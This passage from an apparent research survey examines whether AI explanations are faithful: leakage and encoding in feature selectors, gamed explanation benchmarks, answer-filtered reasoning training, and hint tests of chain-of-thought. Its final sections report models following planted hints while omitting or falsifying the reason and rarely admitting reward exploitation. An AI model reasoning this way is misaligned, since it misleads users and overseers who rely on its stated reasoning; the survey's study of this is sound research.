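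Oosterhuis and colleagues define feature leakage in the same way, with the hidden features in place of the label. They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if its probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values of the features in that set.

This condition is much stricter than a ban on private codes. Suppose an alarm sounds only when two smoke detectors both trigger. Each triggers half the time, independently of the other, and an explanation can show only one of them. A selector that sees both does best by showing a quiet detector if there is one, because a quiet detector guarantees that the alarm is silent. The table shows the reader's average remaining uncertainty about the alarm.

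| Selector | Reader | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Checks both detectors | Trained with the selector | 0 bits |
| Checks both detectors | Trained on random masks | 0.25 bits |
| Chooses without checking | Trained on random masks | 0.5 bits |

A reader trained with the selector learns that it is shown a triggered detector only when both have triggered, so it can always predict with certainty whether the alarm sounds. A reader like EVAL-X hasn't learned this, so it gives the alarm a 50% chance when shown a triggered detector. That happens only a quarter of the time with this selector, compared with half the time if the selector chose without checking the detectors.

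In the middle row, the reader has learned no code, yet it does better than it could if the selector didn't use the hidden detector. This is leakage by the 2024 definition, because the selector's choice depends on a value that the explanation doesn't show.

The example accounts for a disagreement about REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues list it as free of leakage, while Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it leaks in an experiment with ten yes-or-no features and a label calculated from them by a formula. Because the task has only 1,024 possible inputs, they could closely approximate the best accuracy that a selector without leakage could achieve for any number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, which selects and predicts within one network, all beat that limit. REAL-X's random masks make it hard to pass on a private code, but its selector still receives the whole input and can pick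 whichever features make the right answer look most likely. Anyone who wants to know everything that affected a prediction needs the stricter definition.

If an explanation may show only one feature, and the features can occur in any combination, a selector can avoid leakage only by choosing that feature without using the input. It then can't pick the most informative pixel of each image, which is what people wanted such methods to do.

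Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid this problem with SUWR, a method that chooses features one at a time. It chooses the first feature before seeing any values, then uses each value it sees to decide whether to stop or which feature to show next. It can't remove a feature it has already shown. In the alarm example, it would show one detector, stop if that one was quiet, and otherwise show the other. It would always be right and would show 1.5 detectors on average. In the hospital example, it could start with troponin and then choose the image, so troponin would appear in every explanation. On the artificial datasets with a deciding feature, SUWR learned to show that feature first.

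Blank pixels in an explanation don't prove that the selector is signaling the answer through its choices, because an empty area can be real evidence, ruling out items that would fill it. SUWR, for example, correctly identified a picture of a bag from three patches on the bag's edges and an empty patch at the top.

### Attributions computed for one class

A selector that knows the answer can mislead an honest reader by showing only one side of the evidence. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this problem affects many of the most widely used attribution methods. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near the input, both calculate a feature's importance for a particular class. They can therefore give one list of features for "tern" and another for "gull". Jethani and colleagues call such methods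 class-dependent.

Suppose a patient's discharge note implies a 55% chance of readmission and includes the phrase "denies chest pain". An attribution for the class "readmitted" can give "denies" a low score because the word makes readmission less likely. A reader who sees only the high-scoring words finds "chest pain" without "denies", and the chance of readmission appears to be 80%. The highlighted words are all in the note, but without "denies" they falsely suggest that the patient reported chest pain.

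The effect depends on which class the method explains. If it explains the true label, the highlighted features can predict that label better, on average, than the whole input does. No honest summary could do this, so the extra accuracy must come from the label itself. If the method explains the class that the model predicts, its choice depends only on the input, and Jethani and colleagues prove that this kind of average gain is then impossible. For an individual input, however, the predicted class can still look likelier than it should:

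p(predicted class | features shown) > p(predicted class | whole input)

In one hypothetical example, a doctor starting a shift has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model puts the patient's risk of death at 52%, so its predicted class is "dies". Highlights chosen for that class can leave out signs that the patient may survive, even though the model gives the two outcomes almost equal probability and those signs might affect treatment.

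The alternative is to choose features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to what the whole input implies. Jethani and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p is the prediction from the whole input and q is the prediction from the features shown. For the discharge note, p gives a 55% chance of readmission. If the highlights imply 80%, the divergence is 0.55 × log(0.55/0.80) + 0.45 × log(0.45/0.20), or about 0.16 with natural logarithms. If highlights that include "denies" imply 57%, their divergence is only about 0.001, so they score much better on this criterion. A method that looks for evidence of readmission would instead choose the highlights that imply 80%. Jethani and colleagues built two methods that use this divergence, SHAP-KL and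 the faster FastSHAP-KL, and they count REAL-X as a third.

They compared SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL with seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge notes. The reader was a model trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X. When the class-dependent methods explained the true label, the reader scored better with the top features from many of them than with the whole input, on all three datasets. With SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, it mostly scored no higher than with the whole input. It scored slightly higher in two cases, which must be due to error in the reader because these methods don't use the label to choose features. The class-dependent methods exceeded the whole-input score by more, so reader error probably explains only part of their advantage.

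The results were closer when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class instead. The alternatives did better on average for the heart recordings and retinas. LIME and a variant of SHAP scored best on the discharge notes, but their lead was well within the uncertainty. Jethani and colleagues therefore advise against class-dependent methods when the true label determines which class to explain, but make no general recommendation for predicted classes.

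People sometimes want one-sided evidence. For example, a chemist may ask which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing. The method would then explain the same class for every molecule, working or not, so the choice of class would not reveal the answer.

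## Highlighted words that score well without explaining better

Researchers trained networks to select parts of a text before L2X and INVASE did the same for pixels. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used a selector to pick a few words from a review and a predictor to estimate the reviewer's rating from those words alone. They called the chosen words a rationale. Their main dataset was 1.58 million beer reviews with ratings for each beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste. For one five-star appearance rating, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

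The selector and predictor train together to minimise

(predicted rating − reviewer's rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

where a switch is any point at which selected text gives way to unselected text, or the reverse. The penalty on switches favours phrases over scattered words.

Lei and colleagues wanted the rationale to give nearly the same prediction as the whole review, but the first term compares the prediction with the reviewer's rating. Training therefore selects words that predict the label. Later papers call this the maximum mutual information criterion, because the words Z from which a predictor can best recover the label Y are those with the largest mutual information I(Y;Z). This is the objective from the selection argument, except that the explanation must consist of words from the input. The selector can still choose a phrase about the wrong subject.

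### Praise for the taste as a reason for the look

In the beer reviews, the correlation between two aspects' ratings averaged 63.5%. Lei and colleagues expected this to confuse the model, so they built a separate training set for each aspect from the reviews in which that aspect's rating was hardest to predict from the others. After this training, 96% of the words the model selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50%. The high precision came after the researchers had removed much of the correlation from the training data, which they could do because reviewers had rated each aspect separately.

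*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when such correlations remain. A reputable brewery tends to make beer that both looks and tastes good, so praise for the taste predicts a high rating for the look. A selector that starts with neutral words can then improve its score by switching to comments on either the taste or the look.

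They proposed judging a rationale by the text that is left without it. If X is the whole review and X₋Z is the review without the selected words, their criterion favours the words that maximise

KL(p(Y | X), p(Y | X₋Z))

This is the divergence used earlier to compare two sets of probabilities. It is large when removing the words changes the prediction a lot.

To compare the two criteria, suppose that half the appearance ratings are good and half are bad. Suppose also that the appearance comments alone reveal the rating 90% of the time, that the taste comments alone reveal it 80% of the time, and that the taste comments add no information about the rating for someone who has read the appearance comments.

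| Words selected | Information they carry about the rating | Information lost by removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance comments | 0.53 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Taste comments | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| Neutral words | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A selector that moves from neutral words to taste comments gains 0.28 bits under the old criterion but nothing under the new one, so training can only push it toward the appearance comments.

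However, the zero for taste comments is an assumption. Liu and colleagues justify it by supposing that annotators decided the label by reading the appearance comments, but the ratings came from reviewers who had drunk the beer. If a reviewer barely describes the beer's appearance, praise for its taste is still evidence of how they rated its appearance, and removing that praise would change the prediction.

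Liu and colleagues tested the criterion on six sets of beer and hotel reviews, at three rationale lengths. They used an F1 score to measure how well the selected words matched words people had marked. This score combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the method found. The new criterion scored best in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Its largest gain over the strongest earlier method was on palate, from 53.1% to 63.5%, but for appearance at the longest length, the score rose only from 73.4% to 73.5%.

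### Half a rationale, or a full stop

Another objection, from *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), is that training gives the selector little reason to include more evidence once it has found enough to predict the label. If a review says that the food is delicious and that the writer liked it very much, either statement is enough to predict a positive label, so the other adds little information. The researchers tested this by mixing marked words with random words from the same beer reviews. When more than about 60% of the words were marked ones, adding more reduced the predictor's error much more slowly.

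Their alternative is to select the words that give the predictor's internal representation the greatest length, on the theory that a network responds weakly to anything it hasn't learned to use. On beer appearance, F1 was 66.5% with mutual information, 72.7% with the new criterion and 75.2% with both. Combining them was also best on the other three text datasets. Liu and colleagues explain that mutual information gives better guidance early in training, when the selector has found few relevant words, which is a reason to keep it alongside the new criterion.

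A model that selects words can also encode the label in its choice of words, as in the one-pixel explanations of digits. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the whole rationale for a positive rating is a full stop, although nearly every review contains one.

They tried to prevent it with a third network, an attacker, which searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. They then trained the predictor to treat those words as uninformative. With about 10% of the words selected, this raised F1 on beer appearance from 48.8% to 57.8%. Most of the other gains were smaller.

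Unselected words can still affect the prediction, because the selector reads the whole review. In the full-stop example, the rationale leaves out everything that determined the answer. Papers on this method often say it guarantees that unselected words contributed nothing to the prediction, but this is true only of the predictor, which never receives them.

In all three papers, Liu's group judges rationales by how much they overlap with the text people marked. This fits the group's stated aim of explaining how a text relates to its label, not why a particular model gave an output. The overlap measures what this report calls plausibility. It can reveal that a rationale is about the wrong aspect of a beer, but it doesn't test what the output depended on.

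Recent papers still use the criterion despite the dispute. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) trains a selector and a predictor for accurate prediction, as Lei and colleagues did. *Learnable Game-Theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-Centric Self-Explanation Rationalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to improve how the two networks train together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses mutual information for evaluation, scoring the top five highlighted words by the fraction of uncertainty about a label that they remove.

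### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Many highlights come from methods that explain a finished model and have no predictor of their own. Researchers often score these by deleting words and measuring how the model's confidence changes. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examined two such scores from a benchmark called ERASER:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the whole text − confidence without the highlighted words

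sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the whole text

Confidence here means the probability the model gives to the label it predicted for the whole text. ERASER defines sufficiency with the opposite sign, but Hsia and colleagues reversed it so that higher scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model calls it positive with a confidence of 0.7, which falls to 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave a confidence of 0.6, sufficiency would be 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. For this review, comprehensiveness can be at most 0.7 and sufficiency at most 0.3, and the two can never add up to more than 1.

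Both scores depend on how the model responds to fragments such as "like great" or "I this movie. The acting is", which don't resemble real reviews. A drop in confidence may occur because the important words are gone or because the text has become strange. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested whether sufficiency could identify the words a model should focus on in training, and concluded that it was a poor guide.

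Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, tries to solve the problem of strange inputs. It removes the highlighted parts from the training and test examples, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. The retrained model is used to incomplete inputs, so a large drop in accuracy should mean the highlights contained the important information. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to explain.

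Retraining also lets the model learn to predict the label from where words were removed. Suppose a highlighter marks the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, and ROAR replaces these words with blanks. The retrained model can identify the label from the position of the blank, so its accuracy will stay high and ROAR will give the highlights a low score. If a test instead kept only the highlighted words and retrained the model on those, the same highlights would get a perfect score because their position would still reveal the label.

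An experiment in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that a newly trained model can score well even with useless words. Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these words reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% from the same words. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to meaningless patterns in the selections. Some of it was probably memorisation, because the first predictor did not do well on reviews outside its training set.

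### Better scores for the same highlights

Hsia and colleagues then showed that one can raise ERASER scores without improving any explanation. They took a trained model and added a component that recognises whether a text is complete. The model's predictions and highlights for complete texts stay the same, and only its confidence on the fragments used for scoring changes. The table shows the results on movie reviews for attention, integrated gradients and LIME, three common ways of choosing highlights.

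| Highlights | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sum of both scores before | Sum of both scores after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

After the change, random words scored higher than any of the ordinary methods had before it. The paper reports identical figures for random words on a second dataset, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. But on three other datasets, random words after the change also had higher comprehensiveness than the ordinary methods before it.

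People want to know why the model gave its output for a complete review, and the altered model behaves exactly as before on complete reviews. The score can rise from 0.18 to 0.89 without any change in that behaviour, so it must be measuring something other than how well the highlighted words explain the output. This is true even if the altered model counts as a different model whose output on fragments does depend on the highlighted words.

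The result casts less doubt on comparisons of several highlighters on one unaltered model. Before the change, random words had the lowest comprehensiveness, as they should. But even in these comparisons, a small lead for one method could come from how the model happens to handle fragments.

### Information in the choice of words

Puli and colleagues define encoding essentially as Oosterhuis and colleagues define label leakage. Let x_v be the words at a set of positions v, and let E_v be 1 if the explainer highlights exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some highlights that occur with positive probability, the label y still depends on E_v given x_v.

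One of Puli and colleagues' examples uses movie reviews of two forms. Some say that the writer's day was terrible, then that the movie was good or not great. Others first describe the movie as terrible or not great, then describe the day. The fourth word can be "terrible" in both forms, but it describes the day in the first form and the movie in the second. Suppose that 70% of the reviews with "terrible" in that position are negative about the movie. An explainer reads a review in which the day was terrible and the movie "not great". It highlights "terrible" because that word alone is a stronger sign of a negative review. If it never highlights "terrible" when the movie was good, the highlight raises the probability of a negative review from 70% to 100%. The extra 30 points come from the explainer's choice of word. The explanation is misleading because the highlighted word describes the writer's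 day.

Puli and colleagues use the definition to set two standards for scores. A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can get the best possible value. It strongly detects encoding if it rates every non-encoding explanation higher than every encoding one.

Their proofs use an artificial example with three fair coin flips, a, b and c. The label matches coin a 90% of the time if c is heads, and coin b 90% of the time if c is tails. An explainer that shows only the relevant coin, a or b, is encoding, because its choice depends on c, which it hides.

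ROAR and a related test, FRESH, give this explainer their best possible score. As Puli and colleagues describe them, both test how well one can predict the label from the features the explainer didn't select; ROAR masks the selected features and FRESH deletes them. When c is heads and the explainer has selected a, the remaining features, b and c, don't help predict the label. The explanation therefore looks complete, and neither test is even a weak detector. The criterion that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024 has the same flaw, since it also measures only how removal affects the prediction.

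EVAL-X, whose reader trains on random masks, does better. Its score in this analysis is the average log probability that the reader assigns to the correct label. A reader that sees only *a* should assign 70% to the label that matches it, because *a* is relevant half the time. The scores below follow from the 90% rule.

| Flips shown | EVAL-X score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| c and the relevant one of a and b | −0.33 | No |
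| Only the relevant one of a and b | −0.44 | Yes |
| Always a | −0.61 | No |
| Always c | −0.69 | No |

The best explanation gets the highest EVAL-X score, and Puli and colleagues prove that this holds generally, so EVAL-X is a weak detector. It is not a strong detector, because the encoding explanation scores higher than two honest ones. If an explanation may show only one flip, the encoding explanation is the best available.

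Hsia and colleagues report encoding highlights that EVAL-X scores optimally. Their highlighter took the model's predicted label and marked the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the EVAL-X reader was right for 83.7% of reviews, and with 100 words for 92.4%, compared with 92.5% for the original model. This result and the proof can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy, whereas the theorem is about probabilities and assumes a perfect reader. A word that leads the reader to give the right label a probability of 55% counts as much toward accuracy as one that leads it to give 99%. Anyone who uses EVAL-X should therefore report probabilities as well as accuracy.

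### Penalising the choice

Puli and colleagues turned EVAL-X into a strong detector, called STRIPE-X, by subtracting a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average of I(E_v; y | x_v))

The mutual information measures how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond the features' values. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode, and about 0.10 for the explainer that shows only the relevant flip. With α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use throughout, that explainer's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5, while the score for always showing a remains −0.61.

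One test used images containing pictures of cats and dogs, where the colour of one part of the image determined which animal picture set the label. STRIPE-X ranked both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones, while ROAR gave two of the encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation. Jethani and colleagues had designed REAL-X to avoid encoding, but when it could show only one part of each image, it always chose the relevant animal and hid the colour.

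The guarantee holds only if α is large enough, and how large depends on how much an explanation encodes. At any fixed α, an explanation that encodes very slightly could still score higher than an uninformative one that doesn't encode. Estimating the penalty also requires trained models, and a large α multiplies their errors.

Puli and colleagues then tested highlights from Llama 3, a language model. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the movie and the words that mattered to it, including every word it had used to select them. This instruction should have prevented encoding by making the model include the ending, which determines which adjective counts.

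The model highlighted only "hollow" in a review that called the day resplendent and the movie hollow, and only "resplendent" when the ending reversed the adjectives. In more than 70% of the data, it highlighted the right adjective but not the ending. The highlights scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X. A non-encoding explanation scores at least −0.69, which is the score for giving both sentiments a probability of 50%.

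A person might well underline the same single adjective, and the model's omission needn't be a deliberate code, but it still leaves out something the answer depended on. The experiment covered one model from 2024, artificial reviews and the five most common selections, so it doesn't establish how often newer models do this with ordinary text.

### Surviving optimisation

Hsia and colleagues say that a score is fit to be a benchmark only if efforts to raise it necessarily bring real improvements. They consider such efforts legitimate, since the purpose of a benchmark is to encourage them. Their example is the error rate on ImageNet, which researchers could reduce only by making real advances in computer vision.

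Keeping the reader fixed prevents it from developing a code with the selector. In *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026), for example, a selector learns which small tiles of a scanned tissue slide preserve the output of a classifier that doesn't change. But a selector can still learn which inputs influence a fixed reader. Hsia and colleagues did this without access to the EVAL-X reader they were trying to influence. They trained four approximations of it and used them to choose words. With 50 or more words, the real reader's accuracy fell by no more than the 10% they allowed.

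STRIPE-X makes this harder because it also penalises information conveyed by the choice of words. Puli and colleagues suggest training explainers to maximise STRIPE-X, but they haven't tried this. Such training would reward selections whose penalty is underestimated, so a fair test would re-estimate the penalty with new models after training.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't solve the problem with the beer reviews. Suppose a selector always shows the comments on taste as its explanation for a rating of the beer's appearance. Its choice doesn't depend on the rating, so it doesn't encode the rating, and the comments predict the rating fairly well. One could test whether a model used them by replacing the taste comments with those from another review and leaving the appearance comments alone. The result would still read like a normal review, so an unusual input would be an unlikely cause of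 any change in the output.

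## Written reasoning kept because it reaches the right answer

A highlighter can only choose among words that are already in the text, but a language model can explain itself in its own words. Many models now do this before they answer, in a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning that leads up to the answer. Writing out the steps tends to make answers more accurate, so researchers wanted to train models on good examples, but these are expensive to collect from people. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write its own examples and kept those that reached the correct answer. Their method works in rounds:

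1. The model receives a question, preceded by a few worked examples, and writes some reasoning and an answer.
2. If the answer is correct, the reasoning goes into a training set.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked. If it now gives that answer, its new reasoning goes into the training set too, but without the mark, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
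4. The researchers train the original model on this set and use the result for the next round.

This approximately maximises the expected value of

Σ 1[ŷ = y]

where the sum runs over the questions, ŷ is the model's answer and y is the correct one. Each term is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model writes its reasoning on the way to ŷ, but the quality of that reasoning appears nowhere in the sum. Zelikman and colleagues assume that reasoning which leads to correct answers is better than reasoning which doesn't.

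On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, a small model called GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone, 60.0% after training to answer directly, and 72.5% with STaR. The STaR score was almost as high as that of a model 30 times larger that had trained on answers alone.

### A bad argument that passes

One question says a squirrel ran up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The options are a Manhattan apartment, wood, a neighbor's yard, a tree and a basket. A good argument for "tree" would be that squirrels live in trees and dogs bark up at squirrels they have chased. The model instead wrote that the answer must be a place where a small dog would be likely to bark, that squirrels are not small dogs, and that the answer is therefore "tree".

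The remark about squirrels is true but irrelevant. The filter accepts the argument because it compares only the final answer, "tree", with the correct one. If the model had written the same two sentences and concluded "basket", the filter would have rejected them. The model would then have been given "tree" as the correct answer, and could have passed by repeating the two sentences with that ending.

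In some experiments, the researchers left the marks on a few training questions, and the model learned to rely on them. When asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at an airport but chose "train station", the marked answer.

Selecting reasoning by whether its final answer is correct keeps more bad arguments when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly 60% of the time, always reaching the correct answer, and otherwise picks an option at random. With five options, 8% of its attempts are lucky guesses, which make up about 12% (8/68) of the attempts kept. With yes-or-no questions, the share is 25% (20/80). If the task is to add two long numbers, the share is almost zero.

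Zelikman and colleagues saw the same pattern. Faulty working on addition problems nearly always led to a wrong sum, but the researchers expected yes-or-no questions to produce many poor arguments and called filtering these out an open problem. When they sampled the model's output more randomly to get more correct answers, more of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning, and the working on addition problems drifted into nonsense.

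The filter still seems to have improved the reasoning on average. On questions that the model got right both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later argument higher. But they were judging how well the arguments justified the answer, not whether the model had relied on them.

### The same filter in reinforcement learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists STaR among the methods that led to today's training of reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The program can check a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the known one, and code by running tests. This training can also make incorrect attempts less likely, whereas STaR discarded them. But if the score depends only on the answer, a bad argument that reaches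 the right answer still earns the full reward.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured a similar error in code. It examined 2,821 cases in which a program earned the reward but failed further tests, and found that the program was actually wrong in 48% of them (margin of error 36% to 61%). In other cases, the further tests were faulty or had run out of time. The 48% is a share of these suspicious cases, not of all rewarded programs, and it counts wrong programs, not invalid reasoning. Invalid reasoning is harder to count because there is usually no test to run on an argument.

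One response is to reward more than the answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logic problems with separate rewards for a correct final answer, for a proof that a program can check, and for agreement between the reasoning, the proof and the answer. A lucky guess earns only part of the reward. The program checks the proofs and the stated verdicts, but not every sentence of the written reasoning.

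### Explanations that give away the answer

Some of STaR's arguments only repeated the answer, which is a form of leakage. When the model was asked what happened to a singer whose foot caught on a wire, it wrote that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and concluded "stumble".

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They trained a language model to predict another system's output. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that the model could learn to predict from the input alone, the explanation alone, or both. They counted an explanation as leaking the output if the model could predict the output correctly from the explanation alone.

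By this test, people's own explanations leaked about 85% of the time on commonsense questions. They leaked about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Good explanations often mention the answer, so discarding the leaking ones would leave little to study. Hase and colleagues instead measured how much the explanations helped within each group and averaged the two results:

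LAS = ½ (gain among leaking explanations + gain among the others)

The gain here is the simulatability gain, measured against a reader that gets only the input. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| Group | Explanations | Right from input alone | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | 40 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −5 points |

Overall, the reader improves from 60 to 91 correct predictions, a gain of 31 points. The leakage-adjusted score is (40 − 5)/2 = 17.5 points, because the group of 20 explanations that don't leak has the same weight as the group of 80 that do.

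The correction can reverse a ranking. One system in the study wrote its explanations after choosing its answer. The reader predicted that system's answers to the commonsense questions 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people's explanations and answers. After the correction, the system scored −1.3 points and people scored 14.7.

The adjusted score still gives credit for leakage. In the example, 80 bare restatements of the answer would produce the same 40-point gain. The score can also depend heavily on very few explanations. When 97% of the explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score. Jiang and colleagues point out that when all of them leak, one group is empty and the score is undefined.

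Judgments about which explanations leak are also uncertain. When three of the researchers took the reader's place for 600 examples, their judgments matched the reader's in 78% of cases. Most of the disagreements were leaks that the reader had missed.

### Making the reader ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues' own measure, RORA, tries to stop the reader from using leaked labels at all:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Small models tend to rely on shortcuts, so the words that most affect its prediction are probably leaks.
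2. Another model rewrites those words once for each possible label. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False" in one version, while the correct label stays the same.
3. The reader trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in some versions but not in others.

The score is the average increase in the log probability of the correct label when the reader gets the explanation as well as the question. The table compares it with two older measures on the yes-or-no questions from the Chuck Norris example. The measures use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column.

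| Explanation | RORA | LAS | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.024 | −0.038 |
| Relevant facts, then the answer | 0.119 | undefined | 0.145 |
| Question and answer combined in a statement | 0.043 | 0.131 | −0.005 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | undefined | 0.147 |

Only RORA scores the facts higher than the empty explanations, and adding the answer to the facts hardly changes their score. RORA also ranked the explanations of four language models in the same order as people did, but this is weaker evidence for the method because a version without leakage control produced the same ranking. The first step would also miss a leak too subtle for the small model to detect.

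RORA measures how well an explanation supports the correct label. GPT-4's explanations scored 0.283, the highest of the four models, but this doesn't establish that GPT-4 reached its answers through the reasoning they describe. Establishing that requires a counterfactual test.

### Planting a reason

Researchers often run such a test by planting a hint in the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the design to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. A typical test has three steps:

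1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of changed answers for which it does.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, describe a model that was asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, it correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When told that a Stanford professor thought the answer was Hohokam, it switched to Hohokam. In one response, it wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it claimed that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds, giving a false reason for its answer and leaving out the real one.

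With this hint, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time. A non-reasoning model built on the same base did so 7% of the time. Chua and Evans suggest that training on answers alone may be part of the explanation. R1 was rewarded mainly for correct answers, whereas developers often trained older models with a second model that scored the whole response, including the reasoning. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score responses this way, it gave higher scores to those that left out the hint. In the temple-mound example, it gave 0 to the response that mentioned the hint and 9 to the one that didn't.

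A filter that checks only answers may harm candour less than one that rewards convincing reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee candour. Young reports that when Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training on correct answers improved these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

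Models also write false reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did this less often.

### Results on newer models

Young repeated Anthropic's test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The share of influenced answers that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints about a leaked answer key 79% of the time, but only 36% of the time when the hint was that they had given the same answer before. In a rough keyword count, about 87% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint but only 29% of the final responses did, so someone who reads only the response will often miss it.

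These percentages depend a lot on how researchers run the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost twice Anthropic's, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), Redwood Research reproduced Anthropic's figure for R1 only when it used an older model to judge the reasoning. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

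Redwood Research tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All followed some hints, although Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly follow hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But their developer releases only summaries of their reasoning, so the models may mention hints more often in the full text.

Every model was also less likely to acknowledge a hint that pointed to the correct answer than one that pointed to a wrong answer. The median gap was 34 points. It fell to 19 points when the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without the hint. Answer-based training rewards a model for silently following a correct hint, but this doesn't prove that such training caused the gap. A correct answer is also easier to support with a real argument, so a model may rely less on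 a hint that points to one.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted information about the user's opinions instead of an answer. For example, a model might have to discuss a county's vote on resettling refugees for a user whose emails suggest conservative views. The researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, since reasoning can mention the user's views without stating that the answer will follow them.

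All 15 models tested stated this decision less often when they had to infer the opinion from raw emails or notes than when they received a summary. They also stated it less often when the same text came from a software tool instead of the user's message. However, each scenario had versions with opposite opinions, and the answers matched the planted opinion only about half the time. Some of those matches were probably due to chance, so a match is weaker evidence of influence than a changed answer in a multiple-choice test.

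Developers' own reports don't settle whether written reasoning is faithful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report results systematically in its safety reports.

### False or only incomplete?

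Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network does many calculations in parallel, and any readable account must omit most of them. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. With more computation for producing answers, models mentioned hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

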